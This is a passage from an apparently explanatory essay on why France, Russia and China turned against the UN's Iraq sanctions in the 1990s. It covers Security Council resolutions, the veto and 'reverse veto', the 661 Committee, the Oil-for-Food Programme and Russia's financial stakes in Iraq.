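# How France, Russia and China turned against the Iraq sanctions in the 1990s, and what it suggests for sanctions on an AI program

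## What were the Iraq sanctions, and how could one permanent member keep or block them?

The Iraq sanctions were a ban on nearly all trade and financial dealings with Iraq. The United Nations Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member state, imposed them on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It kept most of them in force until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Saddam Hussein's government. Ten of the Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms. The other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a resolution.

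All five permanent members backed the sanctions at the start. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease or end them, and companies from all three held or sought large contracts in Iraq. The United States and Britain disagreed, and the sanctions stayed in place. How far the contracts explain the dissent is still debatable. The same problem would arise if the Council put sanctions on a state's AI program while a permanent member had invested in it, though that case is hypothetical.

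### Resolutions 661 and 687

The first sanctions resolution, number 661, had the narrow aim of getting Iraq out of Kuwait and restoring Kuwait's government. It required all states to stop trading goods with Iraq and sending it money, with exceptions for medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. Thirteen members voted for it, while Cuba and Yemen abstained. The Council also set up the 661 Committee, made up of all Council members, to oversee the ban.

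By the end of February 1991 a military coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. The UN Security Council kept the sanctions but gave them a new purpose in *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April. Twelve members voted for it, including France, China and the Soviet Union, whose seat passed to Russia at the end of that year. Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. France, Russia and China later quarrelled with Washington over the resolution. Iraq accepted its terms within days, and correspondence published by the United Nations confirms that a formal ceasefire then took effect.

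The resolution's main demand was disarmament. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and all material and facilities for making nuclear weapons. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. A new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the chemical, biological and missile sites and supervise the destruction of what it found. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material around the world, would do the same for the nuclear program. Long-term monitoring would follow to make sure Iraq did not rearm.

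The Council then attached different conditions to the two halves of the trade ban. Paragraph 22 set only two conditions for ending the ban on Iraq's exports, which were mainly oil. The Council had to approve a fund to compensate the victims of the invasion, and it had to agree that Iraq had completed all the disarmament steps in paragraphs 8 to 13. The ban would then "have no further force or effect".

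The test for lifting the ban on Iraq's imports was much looser. Under paragraph 21, the UN Security Council would review the ban every sixty days, weighing the Iraqi government's general conduct and in particular how far Iraq had carried out "all relevant resolutions". Paragraph 20 exempted medicine, food if the 661 Committee was notified, and other essential civilian goods if the committee did not object. A separate arms embargo would last until the Council decided otherwise.

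Once Iraq had verifiably disarmed, it could thus expect to sell oil again while its purchases remained under control. Paris, Moscow and Beijing read the text roughly this way. Sarah Graham-Brown, writing in 1995 for MERIP, a research group that publishes on the Middle East, reported that the three held that Iraq was coming close to meeting paragraph 22. The United States and Britain opposed lifting the sanctions in stages and wanted to keep them until Iraq had complied with "all relevant resolutions", a phrase from the paragraph on imports. Some members counted Resolution 688, on Iraq's treatment of its own population, among those resolutions, but it had no precise criteria for compliance. Graham-Brown reported that American officials did not think the Iraqi government could survive if it stopped repressing its people.

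On the wording alone, the French, Russian and Chinese reading of paragraph 22 is the better one, since the paragraph mentions only weapons and the compensation fund. Paragraph 28 supports the American reading to some extent, because in it the Council agreed to review the export ban, too, in light of Iraq's compliance with the whole resolution, which also covered matters such as missing Kuwaitis and stolen property. Even on a narrow reading, the facts were open to dispute. Some of the disarmament steps were promises about the future, such as never to acquire the forbidden weapons, and it is hard to say when a state has "completed" such a promise. Graham-Brown noted that both camps could cite Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM. From September 1994 he said that the monitoring system was in place and under test, but he doubted that Iraq had told the whole truth about its past chemical and biological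 work.

Those who benefited from this vagueness may have welcomed some of it. In a critique of the sanctions, GICJ, a human rights advocacy group in Geneva, attributes the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to American officials and complains that the ambiguity made judging Iraq's compliance a political decision. The complaint comes from an opponent of the sanctions, but it fits the text. Inspectors reported on Iraq's compliance, and paragraph 22 required the Council itself to agree that Iraq had complied.

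### The veto and the reverse veto

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from a permanent member (Galbraith 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*). By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can show its displeasure and still let a resolution pass.

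The UN's founders accepted the veto because the major powers would not join a body that could order enforcement measures over their objection, and the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had faltered without the United States. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a group that follows the Council's work, calls the veto a safety valve for the permanent members. It also shows that they seldom used it in the 1990s, when only ten drafts were vetoed, fewer than in any other decade. Moscow cast no veto between March 1984 and April 1994, and Beijing none between September 1972 and January 1997. But these counts are a poor measure of the veto's influence, because governments often do not bring a draft to a vote when they know it will fail.

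A permanent member can use its veto to block new action by the Council or to stop the Council from undoing what it has already done, which the lawyer David Caron called the "reverse veto" in 1993. Neither resolution 661 nor resolution 687 had an end date, so the sanctions on Iraq would continue for as long as the Council did nothing. To end them, the Council had to decide that Iraq had met the terms of paragraph 22, or that its conduct justified freer imports under paragraph 21, and any permanent member could veto that decision. If fourteen members voted to lift the oil ban and the United States voted against, the ban stayed. Britain could have kept it in place alone in the same way.

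The Council reviewed the sanctions every sixty days, but a review that ended in disagreement left the ban in place. If the Council had included a sunset clause, the ban would have lapsed on a set date unless the Council renewed it, and the United States would have needed nine votes and the consent of France, Russia and China for each renewal. The Council did turn away from unlimited sanctions in later years, and *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette, 2002) covers that change.

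The United States could block any relaxation of the Iraq sanctions that it did not accept. Galbraith writes that its reverse veto prevented the lessening of the sanctions, which is a little too strong, because the Council relaxed them several times and the United States vetoed none of those changes. A member that likes a measure as it stands has the advantage in talks over changing it, because it loses nothing if the talks fail.

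Tightening or redesigning the sanctions also required a new resolution, which France, Russia and China could each veto. One permanent member could therefore keep the existing rules in force indefinitely, but any of the other four could stop it from improving them.

### The 661 Committee

Resolutions came up only occasionally. The 661 Committee handled the daily work, and the fifteen governments usually sent fairly junior diplomats to it. The fullest account of the committee's work is the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). The UN commissioned this investigation, commonly called the Volcker inquiry after Paul Volcker, the former head of the US central bank who led it.

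Soon after its creation in August 1990, the committee decided to act only by consensus of all fifteen members. The reason is not clear from its minutes. The rule gave every member a veto, which in the Council itself only the five permanent members had. After Syria joined the Council in 2002, for example, it could stop the committee from looking into Syria's own imports of Iraqi oil. In practice the five permanent members dominated, partly because they had followed the committee's files the longest. The chair was always an ambassador from an elected member and had little authority. One former chairman told the Volcker inquiry that his power amounted to saying yes when the five agreed.

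The committee used what it called a "no-objection" procedure for goods bound for Iraq. A contract was approved if no member objected within a set time. Any single member could object and place a hold on the contract, and the goods could not move until that member lifted the hold.

By contrast, the committee needed the agreement of all fifteen members to act against a breach of the sanctions, whether by opening an inquiry, sending a warning letter or making a new rule. The default was therefore to do nothing, and one member could prevent any action. Because each member could refuse without persuading anyone else, a government that wanted strict sanctions could use holds to keep goods out of Iraq, and one that wanted loose sanctions could withhold its consent to enforcement.

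### The Oil-for-Food Programme

The committee's workload changed completely when Iraq began to sell oil legally. In two 1991 resolutions, the Council had offered to let Iraq sell a limited amount of oil to buy food and medicine. Iraq refused, officially because the terms infringed its sovereignty. The Volcker inquiry found that Iraqi leaders also refused because they feared relief for civilians would ease the pressure on the Council to lift the sanctions altogether.

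By early 1995 support for the sanctions was weakening, and the United States and other members proposed a version they hoped Iraq would find easier to accept. The Council adopted it in April as resolution 986. That summer Hussein Kamel, a general and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected and disclosed details of Iraq's illicit weapons programs. The prospect of an early end to the sanctions vanished, and Iraq decided to negotiate. It signed an agreement with the UN in May 1996. The first oil left in December, and the first goods arrived in March 1997.

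The arrangement was meant to let Iraq sell oil without receiving the money. A buyer signed a contract with Iraq's state oil marketing company, at a price set by a formula that the 661 Committee approved each month. UN-appointed experts checked the contract, and inspectors watched the loading at one of two permitted terminals, in Turkey and the Persian Gulf. The buyer then paid the full price into a UN-controlled account at a French bank, BNP, in New York. Of each dollar, 53 cents (later 59) went to goods for central and southern Iraq and 13 cents to the Kurdish north, where UN agencies did most of the buying. Another 30 cents (later 25) went to compensation for the invasion of Kuwait. Most of the rest covered the costs of the UN and its weapons inspectors.

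Imports went through a similar process. Iraq drew up a distribution plan, which the UN Secretary-General had to approve. After a supplier signed a contract with an Iraqi ministry, the supplier's government submitted it to the UN through its mission in New York, and the 661 Committee could then place a hold on it or let it through. The bank paid the supplier only after inspectors certified the goods at the border. In later years UN staff could approve many ordinary goods themselves, which left the committee to examine goods with a possible military use.

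The Programme began as a temporary measure that let Iraq sell up to $2 billion of oil every 180 days. The Council raised the limit to about $5.3 billion in 1998 and abolished it in December 1999. By 2003 Iraq had sold more than $64 billion of oil to 248 companies and had bought from about 4,500 suppliers. The Council had to renew the Programme roughly every six months, but this gave the dissenters little leverage over the sanctions themselves, because vetoing a renewal would have ended Iraq's legal oil trade and left the underlying ban in place.

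The most important choice in the design was to let Iraq, not the UN, decide who could buy its oil and, outside the north, who could supply its goods. A 1991 report by the Secretary-General had argued that Iraq could market its oil most efficiently and that it would be very unusual for the UN to trade in oil. If everything was traded at a fair market price, it should hardly have mattered who the customers were. The Volcker inquiry called this assumption flawed, because choosing its trading partners let Baghdad hand out business worth tens of billions of dollars and favor companies from countries it thought sympathetic.

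### What a dissenting member could do

A permanent member that had turned against the sanctions could openly oppose the policy by voting against it in the Council. Votes on resolutions are public, and governments customarily explain them to the other members, though they don't have to. A vote against by France, Russia or China could stop a new measure, but because of the reverse veto it could not end the existing ones.

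A permanent member could also obstruct the administration of the sanctions in the 661 Committee by refusing its consent to a rule or an investigation. This required no public stand on whether the sanctions should exist, and it left less of a record. The committee kept minutes of its formal meetings, but much of the frank discussion took place in informal meetings that nobody regularly recorded. Members other than the dissenters also used obstruction, and the hold worked equally well for a government that thought the Programme too generous.

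A permanent member could also tolerate breaches by its own companies, which required no vote or argument. No international force policed the sanctions on land. Resolution 661 made each state responsible for stopping its own nationals from breaching them, and resolution 687 called on governments to maintain the controls needed to enforce the arms embargo. Under the Programme, oil buyers ordinarily registered with the UN through their home country's mission, and suppliers submitted their contracts the same way, so a government knew which of its companies were trading and was well placed to question them. A government that chose not to do so faced few consequences. The 661 Committee's rules did not require the Committee to investigate reported violations, except in cases of arms trafficking.

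Still, ignoring violations is weak evidence that a country opposed the sanctions. The United States, their firmest defender, tolerated large purchases of Iraqi oil outside the Programme by Jordan and Turkey, two neighbors that the embargo had hit hard.

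## How did France, Russia and China part from the United States and Britain?

France, Russia and China were pressing for an end to the Iraq sanctions at least two years before December 1996, when Iraq sold its first oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme. Russian and Chinese ministers were publicly calling for it by 1994. After the oil sales began, the disagreement also showed in the Council's votes. The three abstained together in October 1997 and again in December 1999, on a resolution that its sponsors hoped would settle the dispute. Between those votes, all three voted for four resolutions that condemned or warned Iraq. None of them vetoed a resolution on Iraq in these years.

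| Resolution | Date | What it did | For–against–abstaining | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1134 | 23 Oct 1997 | Threatened a travel ban on obstructive officials | 10–0–5 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| 1137 | 12 Nov 1997 | Imposed the travel ban | 15–0–0 | For | For | For |
| 1154 | 2 Mar 1998 | Endorsed a new inspection agreement, with a warning | 15–0–0 | For | For | For |
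| 1194 | 9 Sep 1998 | Suspended the regular sanctions reviews | 15–0–0 | For | For | For |
| 1205 | 5 Nov 1998 | Condemned Iraq's break with UNSCOM | 15–0–0 | For | For | For |
| 1280 | 3 Dec 1999 | Extended the Oil-for-Food Programme by a week | 11–0–3 | Did not vote | Abstained | Abstained |
| 1284 | 17 Dec 1999 | Created UNMOVIC and offered to suspend sanctions | 11–0–4 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

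### The dispute before the oil sales

In October 1994, the Christian Science Monitor reported in *Big Powers Arm-Wrestle Over Iraqi Sanctions* that American and British negotiators at the UN opposed French, Russian and Chinese colleagues who wanted the restrictions lifted. Business interests were already involved. Two French oil companies had sent people to Baghdad by mid-1991. Russia signed a cooperation agreement with Iraq in September 1994, and a Russian minister publicly called for an end to the sanctions. A month earlier, a Chinese deputy foreign minister had promised that China would do its utmost to end "this unfair blockade".

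James Placke, an American oil consultant, told the newspaper that the commercial motive was "just as crass as it appears to be". He may have been right, but he was judging from Washington, and the timing fits sincere disagreement just as well. UNSCOM had only just begun testing its long-term monitoring system, so 1994 was about the first time a government could argue in good faith that Iraq was close to meeting paragraph 22. Baghdad later gave friends in all three countries rights to buy oil under the Programme, but those rights cannot have started the dissent, because no oil was on sale under the Programme in 1994.

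Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 set back the case for lifting the oil ban. After that, the permanent members also disagreed about how hard the inspectors should push. In June 1996 Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, and Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, agreed on special rules for sites that Iraq called sensitive. Inspectors would accept some delay at the gate while they watched the exits and the airspace above. Ekeus told the Iraq Inquiry (2016), a British public inquiry into the 2003 war, that every Council member except the United States and Britain welcomed this arrangement.

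In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the new American secretary of state, said in a speech at Georgetown University that the United States disagreed with governments that favored lifting the sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every resolution, and the evidence was overwhelming that Saddam Hussein's intentions would never be peaceful. She added that a change of government in Baghdad could change American policy.

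The speech made further inspections partly pointless, because Washington intended to keep the sanctions even if UNSCOM certified that Iraq had disarmed, and with the reverse veto it could. Aziz told Ekeus afterwards that it would now be close to impossible to persuade Saddam Hussein of the value of cooperating. Aziz had an interest in saying so, but Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General from 1997, made a similar complaint in his memoirs, that talk of never lifting the sanctions let Saddam Hussein claim that the game was fixed whatever he did. Iraq's record, however, supported Albright. Only months earlier, UNSCOM had found an organised system for hiding banned documents and material from its inspectors.

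### The abstentions of October 1997

The Council was still united in June 1997, when it passed resolution 1115, which demanded free access for the inspectors. China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, supported that demand but said that members should consider "gradually lifting sanctions", according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a chapter of the British inquiry's report. In October Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, told the Council he could not say that Iraq was substantially complying.

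Nine members then sponsored resolution 1134, which condemned Iraq's obstruction and threatened to bar the officials responsible from foreign travel if it continued. Ten members voted in favor, while China, France, Russia, Egypt and Kenya abstained.

Sergei Lavrov, Russia's ambassador, gave the most detailed objection. The International Atomic Energy Agency had just reported that its inquiry into Iraq's nuclear program had reached the point of diminishing returns, and Lavrov thought the nuclear file could be treated as closed. The sponsors had refused even to mention that report. He admitted that Iraq's compliance had gaps, above all on biological weapons, but he saw only isolated incidents, which he thought did not justify new sanctions. China's delegate complained that the sponsors had rejected amendments from several delegations. Alain Dejammet, the French ambassador, talked mostly about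 the Council itself. He said that its unity had helped the inspectors make progress and that this text had broken that unity.

The two camps were applying different standards of proof. Bill Richardson, the American ambassador, answered that anything less than absolute certainty was unacceptable, because Iraq had lied so recently and a single missing nuclear device could destroy a city. The nuclear inspectors had said that some uncertainty was inevitable and that how much to accept was a policy judgment, so no inspection could settle the disagreement.

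Britain's ambassador, John Weston, seemed to hint at commercial motives when he regretted that some members could not agree "for whatever reasons of their own". But no French, Russian or Chinese company would have lost a contract because of a travel ban on a few Iraqi officials. If business influenced this vote, it did so indirectly, because the three governments wanted to stay on good terms with Baghdad.

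Six days later Iraq announced that no Americans could take part in inspections. The abstentions may have encouraged it. The timing fits, but Aziz's letter to the Council complained about American pressure and does not prove the link. If Iraq expected the Council to stay divided, it miscalculated, because on 12 November all fifteen members voted to impose the travel ban. Lavrov said the Council had no other way out and that nobody could use the resolution to justify force. France and China also said they wanted a diplomatic solution.

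### Russia's mediation and the February 1998 agreement

Iraq still would not readmit the Americans, and Russia took over much of the diplomacy. Aziz went to Moscow on 18 and 19 November and agreed with Yevgeny Primakov, the foreign minister, that the full inspection teams could return. In exchange, Russia promised in a joint communiqué to work for a quick end to the sanctions. It would seek to apply paragraph 22 "to the letter and without additional conditions", which directly rejected Albright's position.

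The promise depended on Iraq carrying out the Council's resolutions, and *The Moscow Times* reported that Primakov had warned Iraq to expect no relief until its chemical and biological programs were closed down. Russia also could not deliver the main thing Iraq wanted, because the United States could veto any end to the oil ban. It could get only smaller concessions. In early December the Council acknowledged Iraq's legitimate concerns about security and sovereignty and said that the inspectors would move from searching to monitoring as Iraq complied.

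The next crisis, in early 1998, was over eight presidential compounds that Iraq had closed to inspectors. The United States and Britain prepared to bomb while France and Russia looked for a settlement. Alastair Campbell, press chief to the British prime minister Tony Blair, wrote in his diary that Blair feared Saddam Hussein would make Annan an offer that drew the French and Russians away from the American and British position.

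Annan flew to Baghdad and signed an agreement on 23 February. Iraq again promised inspectors immediate and unrestricted access, with diplomats to accompany them into the eight compounds. On 2 March the Council unanimously endorsed the agreement in resolution 1154 and warned of the "severest consequences" if Iraq broke it.

France, Russia and China accepted that phrase only after an argument about what it allowed. They wanted to be sure the Council, not individual governments, would judge a breach and choose the response. Dejammet and Lavrov both said the text excluded any automatic use of force. Qin voted for it too, but said the sponsors' assurances had not removed his fear that someone would abuse it.

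The three also had different reasons for wanting the sanctions to end. Lavrov told the Council that lifting the oil embargo should be the first step once the weapons files had moved to monitoring, which was the Russian reading of paragraph 22. Three weeks later, in Paris, President Jacques Chirac made a humanitarian case to Blair. Campbell summarized Chirac as "basically saying we were killing children through sanctions". Qin usually returned to Iraq's sovereignty and dignity.

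### The end of inspections and the bombing of December 1998

The agreement lasted about five months. On 5 August 1998 Iraq suspended disarmament inspections and allowed only limited monitoring. All three dissenters voted for resolution 1194 in September, which cancelled the regular sanctions reviews until Iraq reversed its decision. If it did, Iraq could have what Annan called a comprehensive review of everything it had done and still had to do. Russia, France and China had been asking for this route out of sanctions.

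The Council agreed on an outline for the review on 30 October. The next evening Iraq stopped all UNSCOM's work, including the monitoring. Aziz later blamed American objections for leaving the terms of the review unclear. Also on 31 October, President Bill Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made regime change official American policy and probably made matters worse. Even so, Iraq's friends on the Council were exasperated. Dejammet called Iraq's decision "unacceptable and irrational", and Lavrov said it broke an understanding that had opened the way to lifting the sanctions.

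Resolution 1205, passed unanimously on 5 November, condemned a "flagrant violation" of resolution 687. China and others had removed a passage declaring the situation a threat to international peace and security, and Lavrov was pleased that the final text contained nothing anyone could read as permission to use force. Jeremy Greenstock, Weston's successor, then told the Council that a serious enough breach could revive the authority to use force that it had given in 1990, before the war over Kuwait. He later told the Iraq Inquiry that his use of the resolution seriously annoyed Lavrov, who had not meant to grant such authority.

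Iraq backed down in mid-November under threat of air strikes. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq was still not fully cooperating, and he withdrew his staff. The United States and Britain began bombing the next day, while Council members were in consultations. Over four days they fired more than 400 cruise missiles and attacked nearly 100 sites.

Russia and China called the attack unprovoked and a violation of the UN Charter. Both accused Butler of distorting the facts to provide a pretext. France was much milder. Dejammet deplored the chain of events that had led to the strikes, but he regretted that Iraq's leaders had not cooperated as they had promised. But France then withdrew from the patrols it had been flying with the Americans and British over the no-fly zones, the parts of Iraq closed to Iraqi aircraft. It said the purpose of the patrols was no longer humanitarian.

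Other Council members also objected to the bombing. Kenya said that Butler's reports did not show a total lack of cooperation. Sweden, which was ready in principle to support force as a last resort, regretted that the Council had been presented with a fait accompli. Opposition to the bombing is therefore weak evidence that a country was motivated by oil or debts. The bombing's most lasting effect on later diplomacy may have been a loss of trust. Marc Weller, a professor of international law, concluded that several states resolved never again to join in finding a breach that others might treat as authorization for war.

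### Rival plans and the Amorim panels

The inspectors did not return, and in 1999 the Council had to decide how to replace UNSCOM. France made the first proposal in January, which was to end the oil embargo and rely on long-term monitoring, with controls on how Iraq spent its money. Dejammet argued that professional inspectors on the ground would do more to prevent rearmament than sanctions that punished the population.

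At the end of January the Council set up three panels under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, to deal with disarmament, the humanitarian situation, and the Kuwaiti prisoners and property that Iraq had not returned. The disarmament panel reported on 27 March. Its main idea was that inspectors could pursue the remaining weapons questions within a system of permanent monitoring. The Council would no longer have to choose between ending the investigation of those questions, as Russia and China wanted, and delaying the move to monitoring until every question was answered.

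The panel also wanted to correct faults that Iraq and its defenders had complained about. It said inspectors should be UN employees, receive intelligence from governments without passing any back, and leave political comment to the Council. But it warned that no system could work without Iraq's consent, and said the fundamental question was how to obtain it.

In April Russia offered a draft that would have approved the panels' recommendations and asked Annan to work out how to apply them. The United States and Britain did not accept it. In May two British ministers, Robin Cook and George Robertson, proposed in a confidential memorandum a package that Council members in the middle ground would consider reasonable, with a larger Oil-for-Food Programme, possible foreign investment in Iraq's oil industry, and a suspension of the export ban if Iraq cooperated and made substantial progress. They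 did not expect Iraq to accept it soon, but they wanted to narrow the split and thought Britain should press Washington to offer Iraq some prospect of relief.

Britain's position was thus closer to France's than the votes suggest. But Britain still saw sanctions as the way to contain Iraq, while France, Russia and China opposed continuing them. All five permanent members wanted inspectors back in Iraq. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo that spring made agreement harder. The Council had not authorized the bombing, Russia bitterly opposed it, and China later cited Kosovo and Iraq together as cases where unilateral force had damaged the Council's authority.

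The negotiations eventually included only the five permanent members, which annoyed some elected members. In late November, with no agreement in sight, the United States used the renewal of the Oil-for-Food Programme to apply pressure. The Council had already extended the Programme by two weeks. On 3 December it voted on resolution 1280, an American draft that extended it by only one more week.

Russia, China and Malaysia abstained on the one-week extension, and France refused to take part in the vote. According to the United Nations press release *Security Council extends oil-for-food programme for Iraq by one week* (1999), Dejammet said that the resolution could not be implemented and that its sponsors were using it for another purpose, by which he meant the talks on the larger text. One week was of little use to a program that had to plan and ship goods over months. The Dutch ambassador,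 Peter van Walsum, said that an elected member could never explain refusing to take part in a vote to the states that had elected it. He wondered whether permanent members had found a way to register deep disapproval without a veto.

France's gesture cost it little. Its absence had the same effect as an abstention, so the resolution passed and the legal oil trade continued.

### The terms of resolution 1284

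Britain brought the larger text to a vote on 17 December 1999. Eleven members voted for resolution 1284, none voted against, and China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC. Its humanitarian provisions took effect at once. They removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales and let many basic goods through without the 661 Committee's approval.

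Its main innovation was a halfway stage between keeping the sanctions and ending them. The text, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999), set out this sequence:

1. UNMOVIC and the nuclear agency would start work in Iraq and, within 60 days, draw up lists of the key remaining disarmament tasks for the Council to approve.
2. They would report when their reinforced monitoring system was fully operational.
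3. Iraq would then have to cooperate "in all respects" for 120 days. The inspectors would judge this partly by its progress on the listed tasks.
4. If their reports were favorable, the Council intended to suspend the bans on civilian imports and exports for 120 days at a time. It would first have to agree on financial controls.
5. If the inspectors later reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, or was acquiring banned items, the sanctions would return on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise.

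The arms embargo would remain throughout, and a permanent end to the sanctions would still depend on resolution 687.

The new terms were easier for Iraq in one important way, since it could get relief before it had finished disarming, but the voting rules were much less generous. The Council stated only an intention to suspend the sanctions, so the suspension needed a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Each four-month renewal needed one too. After a bad report, the sanctions would return automatically, a device now called a snapback, and a single permanent member could prevent the other fourteen members from keeping them suspended. The United States could therefore block relief at any of these three points.

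### Why three permanent members abstained

China objected most directly to this design. Qin wanted the sanctions suspended automatically if the inspectors reported good cooperation, which would have removed the first American veto. He asked why Iraq would comply without a credible prospect of relief. He also wanted the Council to keep tight control of the new inspectors, because he believed UNSCOM had misled the Council, and he thought it pointless to vote before its members had reached consensus.

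France accepted that the Council would decide on suspension and that the sanctions would return if Iraq stopped cooperating, but it objected that the test was unclear. Dejammet took the resolution to mean that progress on the listed tasks should bring suspension and that completing them should allow the sanctions to be lifted, but other members could read the same paragraphs differently. The resolution also asked Iraq to admit inspectors before anyone had settled the financial controls that would apply afterwards. Hubert Védrine, the French foreign minister, said that some countries might "keep on forever saying that the cooperation hasn't taken place", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999).

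The fear was reasonable. Peter Burleigh, the American delegate, said after the vote that if Iraq met the requirements, the Council, "including the United States", could decide whether to recognize its compliance. He thought Iraq was highly unlikely to comply while Saddam Hussein remained in power. A 2002 British Foreign Office paper, which the Iraq Inquiry published, admitted that the text was ambiguous because the five permanent members had been unable to agree.

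Russia had obtained the most changes to the text, and Lavrov listed them. The sponsors had dropped the phrase "full cooperation", which he associated with Butler's report and the bombing that followed. They had agreed that sanctions could be suspended once there was progress on the remaining tasks, rather than once the tasks were nearly complete. They had also cut wording on financial control that, in his view, would have continued the sanctions under another name. The first change mattered less than he suggested, since "cooperated in all respects" is hard to distinguish from "full cooperation", but the second was substantial. Lavrov still saw hidden dangers in the text and complained that certain countries had their own agendas in Iraq, including the no-fly zones and efforts to overthrow its government. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he later told the Council that the vague criteria let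 individual members maintain the embargo "indefinitely".

Malaysia, the only elected member to abstain, made some of the same points. Its ambassador, Hasmy Agam, wanted a definite timetable for lifting the sanctions. He also wanted the Council to hear Iraq before voting, and he opposed any restriction on flights for the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca.

Lavrov blamed the deadlock of 1999 on the bombing of the previous December. He was partly right. After the strikes, Iraq refused to let the inspectors back in, and Russia and China became more suspicious of any text that others might use to justify force. But Iraq had already stopped cooperating in August and October 1998, and the permanent members had been arguing over paragraph 22 since at least 1994. The bombing made that dispute worse and ended the inspections that might have let the Council resolve it.

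Van Walsum was harsher about the abstainers. He said that the sponsors had made one concession after another, and that anyone could have predicted the votes months before. He doubted that all the delegations concerned were ready to support a text that Baghdad disliked. The White House added that France had earlier supported the text. French officials said they had wanted more time to remove the last ambiguities and restore unanimity. That may be the whole explanation, but France's public statements are also consistent with its not wanting to be the only one of the three to vote for a resolution that Iraq had already rejected.

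### Why nobody used the veto

The day after the vote, Aziz said Iraq had hoped some permanent members would veto the resolution, though it appreciated their abstentions. Lavrov said Russia had let it pass because, despite its faults, it offered a chance to break the stalemate. France regarded the end of the oil ceiling as a clear improvement.

A veto would also have achieved very little. It would have left the original sanctions and the oil ceiling in force, with no halfway stage and no new inspectorate to replace UNSCOM. Because of the reverse veto, the dissenters could only choose between the old rules and somewhat better ones. By abstaining, they got the improvements without taking responsibility for the rest, and Lavrov said Russia was not obliged to go along with any attempt to impose the resolution by force. The three may also have wanted to avoid an open break with Washington, but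 they did not say so.

Resolution 1284 was binding despite the abstentions, but Greenstock believed that it had lost political force without the support of three permanent members. Iraq refused to admit the new inspectorate, UNMOVIC. Hans Blix, the former head of the nuclear agency, took charge of it in March 2000 but could not carry out inspections in Iraq.

Greenstock also told the Iraq Inquiry that he did not think any Council member believed Iraq was innocent or honestly trying to comply. He said most of the elected members doubted that the degree of containment was worth the harm to civilians. On that point, France, Russia and China were closer to the middle of the Council than the United States was.

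### The flights of 2000

In 2000 the Council was, in Greenstock's words, "largely exhausted" with Iraq. France and Russia next challenged the sanctions outside the Council, with flights to Baghdad. Dejammet had complained in December 1999 that resolution 1284 did not let air traffic resume, while Burleigh had opposed allowing more flights because they would make the sanctions much harder to enforce. Iraq reopened Baghdad's international airport in August 2000, and Russian and French planes landed there in September. France notified the 661 Committee of its flight but did not wait for approval.

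The legal argument was about resolution 670, which extended the embargo to aircraft in September 1990. Its restrictions on take-off applied to planes carrying cargo. France and Russia concluded that a passenger flight without commercial goods required notice but not permission. The United States and Britain held that the committee had to approve each flight. The wording of resolution 670 gives the French and Russian view some support. Resolution 1284 counts against it, because the Council specifically exempted pilgrimage flights without cargo, which would have been unnecessary if all flights without cargo were already allowed.

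The sanctions committee could not give an authoritative ruling on the flights, because it decided by consensus and France and Russia were both members. Planes from Jordan and other Arab countries followed within weeks. The consensus rule had for most of the decade favored whoever wanted to keep the sanctions unchanged, but in the dispute over flights it favored the governments that had stopped observing the sanctions.

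## What did Russia stand to gain from ending the sanctions?

Iraq owed Russia billions of dollars for Soviet weapons. Russian companies had signed contracts to develop Iraqi oilfields, and they bought more oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme than companies from any other country. The sanctions affected these stakes differently, though press reports often grouped them together. The debt and the oilfields would bring in little or nothing until the sanctions ended, while the oil trade already made money and existed only because of the sanctions.

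| Stake | Reported size | What Russia needed in order to profit |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet-era debt | $5 billion at the end of 1990, over $7.8 billion by August 2000 | Iraqi control over oil income, and a government in Baghdad willing to pay |
| West Qurna contract (1997) | About $4 billion | An end to sanctions, and a government that honored the contract |
| Zarubezhneft and Tatneft contract (2001) | $11.1 billion | The same |
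| Oil bought under the Programme (1996–2003) | $19.3 billion in purchases, with a far smaller profit | Continued favor from Baghdad, but no change to the sanctions |

### The Soviet-era debt

Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 cost it $150 billion, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the 2004 Duelfer report. Charles Duelfer led the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion and questioned its captured leaders. Iraq borrowed much of the money for the war from its Gulf neighbors and from the Soviet Union, its main arms supplier, which sold it weapons on credit. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its claims on foreign debtors, including Iraq.

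Published figures for Iraq's debt to Russia vary widely. In late 1997 Rachel Ingber compiled press reports on Iraq's foreign business for the Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, and listed a debt of $5 billion at the end of 1990. In August 2000 Igor Ivanov, Primakov's successor as foreign minister, wrote to Kofi Annan that Iraq could not repay a debt of more than $7.8 billion. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), the final report of the Volcker inquiry, quotes his letter. After the invasion, MEED's *Putin condemns US-led invasion* cited a figure of only $3.5 billion from the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments that includes Russia.

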